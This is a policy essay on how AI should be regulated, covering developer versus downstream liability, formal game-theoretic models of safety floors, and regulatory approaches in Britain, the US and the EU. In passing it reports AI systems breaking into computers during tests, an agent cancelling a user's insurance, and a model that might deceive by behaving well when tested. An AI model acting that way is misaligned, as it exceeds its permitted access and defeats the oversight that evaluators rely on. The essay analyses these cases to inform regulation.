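Lawmakers could instead treat dangerous testing as a regulated use, much as governments treat work with dangerous pathogens. Anyone who tested a model's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced would need secure facilities and would have to report accidents. This rule would fit the use-based approach because it applies to an activity, and it would also cover contractors. SB 53 places duties only on developers, but Anthropic's three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.

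But a rule limited to hacking tests might have missed the Medicare breach, since OpenAI described that model only as searching for answers during an evaluation. A rule sure to cover it would have to include ordinary tests of any agent capable of breaking into a computer, and lawmakers would need a way to identify those agents.

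## Who fixes a fault: developers, downstream firms and a formal model

When an AI product is faulty, somebody is usually legally responsible. A hospital is responsible for its triage tool, and an employer for its hiring software. But the responsible organisation often can't repair the fault. Sector rules put most duties on firms near the end of the supply chain, so the rules work well only if those firms can find and fix problems in models that somebody else trained.

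### What each firm knows

Suppose a language model occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document, and software firms have built products on it for hospitals, banks and employers. Hospital staff could read that a patient must have penicillin when she must not have it. A bank could read that an applicant has missed a payment when he hasn't, and an employer could read that a candidate was dismissed from her last job when she wasn't.

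The developer may know from its own tests that the model handles negatives badly in long texts, but it doesn't know that a particular hospital relies on the model for allergy notes. The hospital knows how much an allergy note matters but hasn't seen those tests. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same pattern all the way from developer to user. Developers know how their models tend to fail, and users know what harm a failure would do. The firms in between, which adapt the model to a particular job, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

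Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk in a product it uses:

- Another company in the chain knows about the risk but keeps it confidential for commercial reasons.
- The company that created the risk doesn't know about it either.
- The risk comes from combining several companies' technology, so it appears only once the product is in use.

A duty to pass on test results would help when a company has not disclosed a risk it knows about, but not when nobody has discovered the risk.

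Microsoft funded this research, and because it sells AI products, it has an interest in how the law divides responsibility. But the pattern isn't in much doubt. Bank regulators' guidance on vendors' models already assumes that a bank can't see everything about them, and the FDA has suggested getting information directly from a model's developer for much the same reason.

Downstream firms can also reduce the harm from a fault. The maker of the hospital product could program it to show every sentence about allergies from the original document beside the summary, which might protect patients better than a slightly improved model would. But that wouldn't help the bank, and the maker is unlikely to think of it before learning about the fault.

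### One fault in many products

Suppose the model makes this mistake in one summary out of 1,000, and 200 firms in five sectors use products built on it. If each firm checks 100 summaries before launch, each has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. About 19 of the 200 firms would see it, and most of them would probably treat it as a fluke.

A firm would have to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If all 200 firms did that, they would check 600,000 summaries to learn what the developer could have learned from 3,000. A sector regulator isn't much better placed than the firms. If it oversees 40 of them, perhaps four have noticed anything, and it has no particular reason to ask whether another sector has had the same problem.

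One of Ritchie's main arguments for a British regulator of frontier models, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, is that a government that wants models to resist attempts to get round their safeguards can ask the developers once or ask intermediaries "thousands of times". The intermediaries, Ritchie argues, have neither the expertise nor the means to make models resistant. Ritchie compares regulating models to car law, which regulates how people drive and also requires every car to have seatbelts.

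The comparison with seatbelts works for some faults, but a model is harder to test. Wang and colleagues explain that a program with one task has an obvious target for testing, a limited range of inputs, and reproducible results. A general-purpose model lacks these. Its behaviour also changes with fine-tuning and with a software firm's instructions, so the developer's test results may not hold for the finished product. They conclude that rules on the model itself tend to be broad but shallow.

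Duplicate testing is therefore wasteful for faults that appear wherever people use the model, like the missing "not", and the developer should test for those. Each hospital or software firm still has to test what depends on the setting, such as whether a tired doctor reads the original sentence beside the summary.

Sharing results would also help. If the 200 firms each check 100 summaries, together they check 20,000 and see about 20 mistakes. Anyone who could see all 20 would spot the pattern, even if the developer had tested nothing.

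The developer is also better placed to make repairs, because it can correct the model once for every product that runs on its servers, much as Waymo updated its whole fleet. But an update can introduce a new fault in all those products at once, and firms that run their own copies of an open-weight model don't get the update until they replace those copies.

### Who pays

If a patient dies because of the penicillin note, a court may have to decide who pays. The principle Curl and Rozenshtein applied to agents, which is to look for whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to do too little. Here the developer could repair the model and the software firm could display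 the original sentence, so both need a reason to act.

American law gives developers a fairly weak reason to fix faults. Wang and colleagues explain that liability usually depends on whether the defendant could foresee the harm, and that courts have been reluctant to blame makers of general tools. For example, telephone makers aren't held liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

The rules on components also fit fine-tuned models poorly. A company that supplies part of a larger product is generally liable only if the part is defective, if putting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in putting it there. The rule suits a tyre, because an engineer can take it off the car and examine it. Nobody can take a fine-tuned model apart in the same way, so a court may need a long and expensive inquiry.

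According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to makers of defective components and software. The paper treats an AI system as a set of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. A hospital would not be responsible for layers it can't control merely because a document names it as the system's owner.

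*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no jurisdiction has yet divided this liability deliberately. That seems slightly too strong, since Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination between developers and users according to fault. But most places still leave the question to courts, as in the Workday case, which concerns the liability of a hiring software maker.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

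Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety beforehand, and must then choose which firm has to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study that choice as a game, a simplified situation in which each player picks its best move knowing how the others will respond. The two players are the developer of a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a field such as medicine.

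The simplest version of the game describes the technology by a single number, its safety, which starts at 0. It has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety to a level d, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises safety further, to a final level s, or walks away.
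5. The product earns revenue in proportion to s, and the firms share it. If either firm has walked away, both get nothing.

Costs are quadratic, so doubling the size of an improvement quadruples its cost. With every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and revenue split equally, the firms gain:

- Developer: 0.5s − d²
- Specialist: 0.5s − (s − d)²

Without any rules, the specialist, which moves last, earns 0.5 in revenue for each extra unit of safety. Its marginal cost is twice the improvement it has made so far, so it stops after adding 0.25, however much the developer added. The developer knows this and makes the same calculation, so it also adds 0.25. Safety ends at 0.50, and each firm gains 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

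Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below what the market already provides. If the developer carries on as before, it makes a profit of 0.1875. If it does nothing, the specialist must do all the work, which costs 0.49², or about 0.240. The specialist's share of revenue is 0.245, so it makes about 0.005 and stays in the market. The developer collects 0.245 and has no costs, so it prefers to do nothing. The rule reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49 and moves almost all the profit to the developer.

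The loss of safety can be larger than that. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule, and a floor of 0.38 reduces safety to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before, so the rule changes nothing.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
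|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.229 | 0.90 | 0.397 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the specialist works differently. If the regulator requires 0.90 and the developer does nothing, the specialist would face a cost of 0.81 against revenue of 0.45, so it leaves the market. The developer would then earn nothing, so it does just enough work, 0.229, to keep the specialist in. Safety rises to 0.90, but the specialist makes no profit because its costs equal its share of the revenue.

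The result therefore counts only against weak rules on use. A floor at or above the level that the market would reach by itself can't reduce safety, because the specialist must meet it or leave. But under the strict rule, a real firm that expected no profit might leave the market, and small firms would probably leave first.

The table also suggests a reason to be careful when a developer says governments should regulate only uses. The developer gains more under each of the three floors that apply only to the specialist than it does with no rules.

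### Why rules on both firms can help both

With floors of 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the specialist, safety doubles and both firms gain more than they would without rules. This seems odd at first, since the firms could have chosen those levels themselves.

Each firm pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue from it. Suppose both promised to add 0.50. After the developer had done its part, the specialist could raise its own gain from 0.25 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't do the extra work. A binding rule makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation.

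A safety floor on the developer alone lets the specialist do less. With a floor of 0.50, safety reaches 0.75 and the developer bears most of the cost. A floor above about 0.68 would make the developer quit, so in this example a rule on the developer alone can't bring safety above about 0.93. Laufer and colleagues argue for having rules on both use and developers.

### How far to trust the result

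Laufer and colleagues prove that, with one safety score and quadratic costs, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety for every revenue split that leaves both firms a share, equal or not. In their own version of the 0.49 example, the firms bargain over the revenue. The developer gets about 88% of it and gains 0.370, while the specialist gains nothing. The developer does nearly as much safety work as before, but safety falls to 0.49.

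The effect is larger when the developer takes a bigger share. This may be realistic, since many downstream firms depend on a few providers of leading models.

The paper also includes solutions to 49,686 numerical versions of a game in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. Weak safety floors aimed mainly at the specialist again reduced safety. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a floor on the developer removed that effect.

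But the assumptions are demanding:

- A single number measures safety, and everyone can see it. A real product can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another.
- Every firm obeys the rule. New York City's bias-audit law showed how easily firms can decide that a rule doesn't apply to them.
- Revenue rises with safety, so customers notice safety and pay for it. A hospital that can't detect a missing "not" won't pay more for a model without the fault.
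- The firms settle the revenue split before they do any safety work.
- The specialist can do the same kind of safety work as the developer, at the same cost.

The assumption about equal costs matters most here, because downstream firms often can't retrain a model. Suppose the specialist's safety work costs ten times as much and everything else stays the same. Without rules, safety reaches only 0.275. A floor of 0.90 on the specialist alone no longer raises safety to 0.90. To keep the specialist in the market, the developer would have to do so much of the work that it would lose money, so nobody sells the product. A strict rule on use therefore works only if the regulated firm can do the safety work or buy a better model.

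Nobody seems to have tested the backfiring effect against real data. A researcher would need to know how much developers spend on safety before and after a rule on use takes effect, and developers don't publish comparable figures.

A newer model contradicts the main result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency could lose money or damage its reputation. In this model, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety whether the regulator imposes it on the provider or on the firms, and weak rules don't backfire.

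Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of competition and bargaining over fees. Timing may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work before negotiating fees, so a provider that did none would have a worse product to sell. This order seems closer to how companies buy access to a finished model, although the earlier model may better fit large customers with long contracts.

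The two models agree more about the developer. Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every downstream firm and its fees don't fully reflect that benefit. Competition, by contrast, generally pushes downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Strict rules can still cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks.

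The claim that weak rules on use reduce safety is unproven, so it would be a mistake to oppose a modest hospital or hiring rule because of it. The claim that developers lack enough reason to fix shared faults is better supported, but it doesn't directly support laws like SB 53, which set no minimum level of safety.

### Sectors that suffer different amounts of harm

A developer's single model may also do far more damage in some sectors than in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study how fast different sectors should adopt a new technology when nobody yet knows whether it will prove disastrous. Their formal model has many sectors but does not include a developer.

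Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. It is therefore best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

The model's illustration assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. These figures are not forecasts, since the 20% is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the result about faster improvement depends on the damage exceeding the benefits.

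Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster in social media would do damage worth four times the sector's output each year, and the platforms would bear a loss equal to that output. In banking, the damage would be twice the sector's output, and the banks would bear a loss of one and a half times output. The platforms have less to lose relative to output, so they adopt first, although society would prefer them to adopt last.

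A tax on using the technology could correct this if each sector had its own rate. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the right rate from the damage that firms ignore. With the numbers in their illustration, and the slower rate of improvement, it starts at about 0.36 times that damage:

- Social media ignores damage worth three times its output, so its tax should be about 107% of output.
- Banking ignores damage worth half its output, so its tax should be about 18%.

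An 18% tax on everyone would be right for banks but far too low for the platforms, while a 107% tax would keep banks from using a technology they should adopt. At any single rate, the platforms would still adopt before the banks, which is the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that rules that treat all sectors alike help but are generally not enough. The exception is when firms that would do more damage would also bear more of it, so that they adopt in the right order anyway.

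They also consider letting low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. Unlike a single tax, this can improve the order in which sectors adopt, and combining the two policies generally works better than using either alone. But a regulator needs a rough idea of the damage in each sector to set these policies. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors have adopted the technology. In practice, trying it in a few places might reveal problems sooner. They acknowledge that faster adoption might be best if other rules could prevent misuse.

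### Fitting the two results together

Laufer and colleagues ask which firm in a supply chain should have to make a product safe, while Acemoglu and Lensman ask whether every sector should face the same rule. These are different questions, so someone could accept both answers. Because a rule on the developer applies equally to every product built on its model, by itself it will be too lax for hospitals or too strict for spelling correction. Rules for each sector can reflect those differences, but they may give the developer too little reason to repair the faults that its customers share.

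This suggests a common minimum standard for the developer, with stricter requirements in the sectors where a failure would do the most damage. In the example, the developer would have to show that its model rarely drops the word "not". The maker of the hospital product would also have to show that doctors notice when it does.

The combination is plausible, but neither paper proves that it is best. The adoption model's uniform rule is a tax on use, so its lesson applies to a safety rule for developers only by analogy. Neither formal model includes the problem of measuring how safe a general-purpose AI model is. Measuring the missing "not" is manageable, since the developer can have the AI model summarise 3,000 documents and count the mistakes. A tendency to deceive is much harder to measure, because an AI model that deceives people might behave well during the test.

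## Coordinating sector regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Combining a common standard for developers with stricter rules in the riskiest sectors would require many public bodies to share information and agree on who does what. Britain, the United States and the European Union divide responsibility for AI regulation differently. Britain asks its existing regulators to apply shared principles. The White House also wants existing regulators to oversee AI, although the federal government has cut staff at some of them. The EU has one AI law for every sector and relies on existing authorities to enforce much of it.

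### Britain's shared principles

In March 2023 the British government decided against an AI law or an AI regulator. It set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would interpret these in their own fields, such as the FCA on fairness for lenders and the medicines regulator on safety for medical software. The principles had no legal force. In February 2024 the government confirmed the plan in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* and promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. At £100,000 a person, that would pay for 100 specialists for one year, shared among the regulators of medicine, finance, energy, communications and other fields.

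In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, describes this approach as adaptable and grounded in context, but finds that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to regulate AI. Some activities also have no clear regulator, so a principle such as fairness has little effect there. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, and that government departments' own work, such as running the benefits system, is often not directly regulated.

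The British government began to analyse gaps in regulators' powers in early 2024, which the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called "a welcome first step". The main regulators told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Their confidence is weak evidence, because a harm that falls between two sectors may not appear in either regulator's records. The committee concluded that the sector approach was right but that the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

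Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A government update on AI in September 2026 did not list a bill to introduce those rules.

### What British regulators have done

British regulators have been fairly active without new legislation. The FCA reviewed how financial firms were preparing for models that are good at hacking. According to the law firm TLT (2026), it warned that these models were finding flaws faster than many firms could respond.

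The FCA also plans to use AI agents in its own supervision, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. One will monitor about 9,000 small firms that report trades, using data that grows by a billion rows a day. In 2028 the FCA will take over anti-money-laundering supervision of 60,000 legal and accounting firms. Spending one day a year on each would take about 240 full-time staff, so some automation seems unavoidable. Automated monitoring works best when firms already submit structured data, as they do for trades, and would be much harder to use on a chatbot's advice.

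The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, dealt with Muse, the Meta agent that Amazon blocked. It reminded companies that they must explain an agent's risks clearly and give customers real control over what it can do. Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer to British consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Because consumer law covers both banking and shopping products, the CMA did not have to decide which of the two Muse was.

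The CMA also belongs to a forum with the FCA, the data-protection regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the four issued a joint statement on agents. Coordinating this way takes few resources, and it should help when an agent crosses from one member's field into another's. But the forum doesn't include the medicines regulator or the benefits department, so it would cover only some of the events in the jobless household's afternoon. The CMA also depends on consumers to report problems, and the woman whose agent cancelled her insurance might not notice until she needed a doctor.

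### Calls for a regulator of models

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which found gaps in protection, uncertain legal liability and a fragmented set of regulators. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The proposed regulator could test systems before sale and withdraw risky ones.

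Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single regulator might not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI. This is a good objection to replacing the existing regulators, but a much weaker one to a body that tests models and leaves hospitals' use of AI to the medical regulator.

The House of Commons business committee proposed something closer to that division in *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend services. These powers would apply during development, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal powers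 to access models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and weak controls on internal deployment.

Britain has technical expertise in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The 2026 Budget gave it £120 million, twelve times the sum promised to all the sector regulators in 2024, according to another round-up from the Society for Computers & Law. But Ritchie argues that AISI can't make a company take part in testing, and has no power to act if it finds a serious danger. Companies now get useful free testing from AISI, but they may become less willing to share dangerous models, because a warning could help somebody sue them for negligence. Ritchie proposes enforcing the voluntary promises that most leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including testing before release.

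Developers could also become more guarded with AISI if they feared it would pass what it learned to a regulator. Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share, and the business committee also wants them separate. This protects AISI's access, but the regulator couldn't simply act on AISI's private findings and would need its own power to demand the same tests.

In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the British government did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or a legal basis for AISI. It emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

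Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted international principles before a domestic AI law. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. The compact would cover human control, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent checks, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

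An agreement among governments could reach American and Chinese developers that Britain struggles to influence alone. But it is at least a year away, and the business committee said that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### A cybersecurity bill that reaches models

Britain has come closest to regulating models with an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026. Twelve sector regulators enforce the existing cyber rules, which cover essential services such as energy and water, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. The bill would extend them to data centres and some IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

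Commentators disagree about how far the AI amendment reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When asked in the House of Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. Miller sells AI security products, but he makes a good point that reporting near misses would remain voluntary, so they may go unreported. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government will consult industry and set out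 the details in later regulations.

Sector rules can reach model developers by placing duties on providers of regulated services, such as power companies, and extending those duties up the supply chain. This approach would not have covered Hugging Face, which doesn't run an essential service, and it might not cover the British government. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected was AI-enabled, the government promised to review whether the new rules should apply to its own services.

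Smith worries that regulation delays Britain's access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law when the researchers counted these delays, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain the 7%. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what an AI law might add, though they differ in other ways too.

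### The American plan

In March 2026 the White House published the *National Policy Framework*, which recommended that Congress not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry standards. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under relaxed rules.

The framework would have Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. But they could not regulate AI development, punish developers for crimes that others commit with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

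Together these proposals would put into practice the claim that sector rules are enough. The ban on regulating development would threaten laws like SB 53, and the framework contains no federal equivalent. It recommends only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that frontier risk is not a major focus of the framework and expects that the administration would rather Congress bar the states from regulating these areas and not regulate them itself.

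The framework could also weaken rules on use. A company might argue that Colorado's requirement to tell job applicants about the company's ranking program is an undue burden, since rejecting an applicant is generally lawful without AI. CSET says it is unclear whether the wording covers decisions about jobs and healthcare, and that the framework doesn't specify how sector regulators would govern AI. The recommendations have no legal force, and CSET thought Congress was unlikely to pass them unchanged.

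### Staff, independence and improvised powers

Regulating AI through existing agencies requires those agencies to have enough staff. In February 2025 the federal government dismissed many recent hires, including some FDA medical device reviewers, and within days asked many of those reviewers to return. In March the health department announced another 3,500 job cuts at the FDA, though it said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. Over the next year and a half the FDA's list of AI devices grew by almost a third.

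In April 2025 the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and the courts were still considering the case at the end of the year. The EEOC went most of 2025 without enough commissioners to vote on major matters, because President Trump had removed two of them.

Independence may be harder to restore than staff numbers. A February 2025 executive order requires agencies that Congress made independent, including the SEC, to send significant rules to the White House for review. It also covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, but not its interest-rate decisions. Presidents may reasonably want consistent policy across agencies, but if one official can redirect all the sector regulators at once, as happened with disparate-impact cases, having several regulators protects less against a single bad judgement than Narayanan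 and Kapoor hoped.

In June 2026 the US government acted to control frontier models without going through a sector regulator. It used export controls against Anthropic and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. The US actions also left America's allies without a say. Ritchie points out that Britain had no equivalent power when the United States cut off non-Americans from one of Anthropic's models.

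On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The companies have an incentive to comply while the president is paying attention, but a sector regulator can't use the accord to get information or order a repair.

By early December, a month after the midterm elections, Congress had not agreed on an alternative. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let developers pay the people who evaluate their models. Critics doubted anyone would ever use the bill's power to block a dangerous model, because the bar was so high. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

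### The European Union's two layers

The EU's AI Act adds one set of duties to existing sector law and relies partly on existing regulators to enforce them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, financial supervisors enforce its rules on banks' lending software, and a bank can meet some of its duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires. Authorities that check the safety of products such as lifts and toys enforce the Act for AI inside those products. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they update the rules for those vehicles.

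The Act also gives national authorities a way to get information from a model's developer. Suppose a French company sells hiring software built on an American language model, and applicants complain that it rejects people with gaps in their employment:

1. The national authority asks the software company for its technical documents and test results.
2. The company supplies what it has, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer won't tell it.
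3. The authority sends a reasoned request to the AI Office in Brussels, which has powers over the developer.
4. The AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. An American regulator in the same position has no equivalent of step 3. The FDA has only suggested that a model's developer might volunteer a confidential file.

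National authorities haven't had much chance to try this, because the EU postponed the duties it is meant to support. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products covered by EU safety law moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

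The EU has regulated general-purpose models before specific uses, the reverse of the order that supporters of use-based rules would choose. The Commission can already fine developers of these models, but a hospital that uses a chatbot for triage has until December 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. Until then, the hospital must rely on medical-device law, data-protection law and its own judgement.

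### The biotechnology precedent

The United States has divided regulation of a general-purpose technology among existing agencies before. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, on the assumption that existing laws could deal with genetically engineered products. The Department of Agriculture became responsible for plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and some microbes, and the FDA for food and drugs, without Congress creating a new agency.

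The framework has lasted for 40 years, and companies have brought many engineered crops to market under it. Reviews of the scientific evidence have generally found that the approved foods are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts, which is an important point in its favour. But its record also includes problems that resemble those of AI:

- An approval for one use didn't stop other uses. In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink maize for animal feed but not for people, because it contained a protein that might cause allergies. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 food products. Investigators found no proof that anyone had an allergic reaction to it.
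- Old laws fitted new products badly. The FDA treated a fast-growing salmon as though the added DNA were a veterinary drug, and approved it in 2015, about 20 years after the company first applied.
- Companies could design products to avoid review. The Agriculture Department's powers depended on plant pests, so in 2011 it decided that it couldn't regulate a herbicide-resistant grass made without any pest's DNA.
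- Agencies took a long time to settle who was responsible. Only in 2017 did engineered mosquitoes meant to reduce the mosquito population move from the FDA to the EPA.

StarLink maize is the closest parallel to a general-purpose model. Grain from different farms mixes in the same silos, so a rule that depended on what each buyer did with the maize was very hard to enforce. A model that a hospital bought for paperwork can similarly end up giving medical advice, and regulators have no equivalent of a silo to inspect.

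The framework also worked partly because its main assumption was right. The way scientists made engineered crops did not in itself make them dangerous. That assumption fails for AI if training can give a model a tendency to deceive. Even in biotechnology, the government regulated more than products. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health has set safety rules for laboratory work with engineered DNA, which bind institutions that receive its funding. No comparable rules cover tests of a model's hacking skills.

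### Designs for closing the gaps

People have proposed five main ways to close the gaps between regulators, and the proposals can be combined. Three problems described earlier are a useful test of them: a fault that appears in many products, like the missing "not"; an assistant or agent that has no single regulator; and a break-in during a developer's own tests.

| Design | Fault shared by many products | Assistant or agent with no single regulator | Break-in during testing |
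|---|---|---|---|
| Central technical hub | Can find it | Can find it | Only if it has access to the developer's tests |
| Duty to map gaps | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Wider powers for existing agencies | Each agency can investigate its own part | Only if one agency has authority | Probably not |
| New AI agency | Can order a repair | Can set rules | Can set rules, if its powers cover testing |
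| Developer duties beside sector rules | Developer must test or repair | Partly | Yes, if the duties cover internal use |

### A central technical hub

A hub would employ people who understand models and let every sector regulator consult them. It could also collect test results from firms in every sector and so recognise a shared fault like the missing "not" even when each regulator had seen only a few cases.

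*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a more detailed design. It responds to an idea that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has promoted, to create an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision.

Frazier thinks one such body for AI would hold too much power, because a decision to expel a developer could keep its product off the market. He also thinks it wouldn't stay private for long. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. The exchanges fell short, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Courts have recently questioned how much a private body can punish companies before a public agency has reviewed the case.

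He would divide the work instead:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical body in the Commerce Department, decides which models count as frontier models and sets a minimum standard for testing them.
2. Private evaluators specialise in one danger, and compete. Those that test for hacking answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and those that test for biological risks answer to the health department.
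3. The supervising agency compares the evaluators and intervenes if one repeatedly misses serious risks.
4. Only a public agency can make final decisions to punish a developer or block a model.

This would give sector regulators a role before release without requiring each to learn how to test a model. It also separates testing, where competition may help, from coercion. Frazier wants a common minimum because he recognises that a developer might look for the most lenient evaluator. But his design still needs capable agencies at every step, and he concedes that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate these risks. It would also suit recognised dangers better than the mistake made by the household's agent, which was neither a cyberattack nor a biological risk.

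### A duty to map gaps, and wider powers

A law could require each regulator to publish an annual list of AI harms in its field that it lacks the power, evidence or staff to address. Ministers would have to respond to each item. This would cost little and make it harder for an agency to claim that there are no problems because nobody has complained.

Governments have tried softer versions of such a duty, including Britain's 2024 analysis. In 2020 the White House told American agencies to publish plans describing their authority over AI, but a Stanford review two years later found plans from only five of the 41 agencies it examined. A duty would therefore need a deadline and somebody outside the agency to check the answers. The state auditors who checked how New York City enforced its bias-audit law would be a good model for that check.

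Regulators may also need more powers to close the gaps that mapping reveals. In 2023 Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed that Congress let agencies demand data, documents and access to algorithms in their fields, and write rules for kinds of algorithm that make especially important decisions. With such powers, the EEOC could have obtained Workday's records for all its customers without waiting for a private lawsuit.

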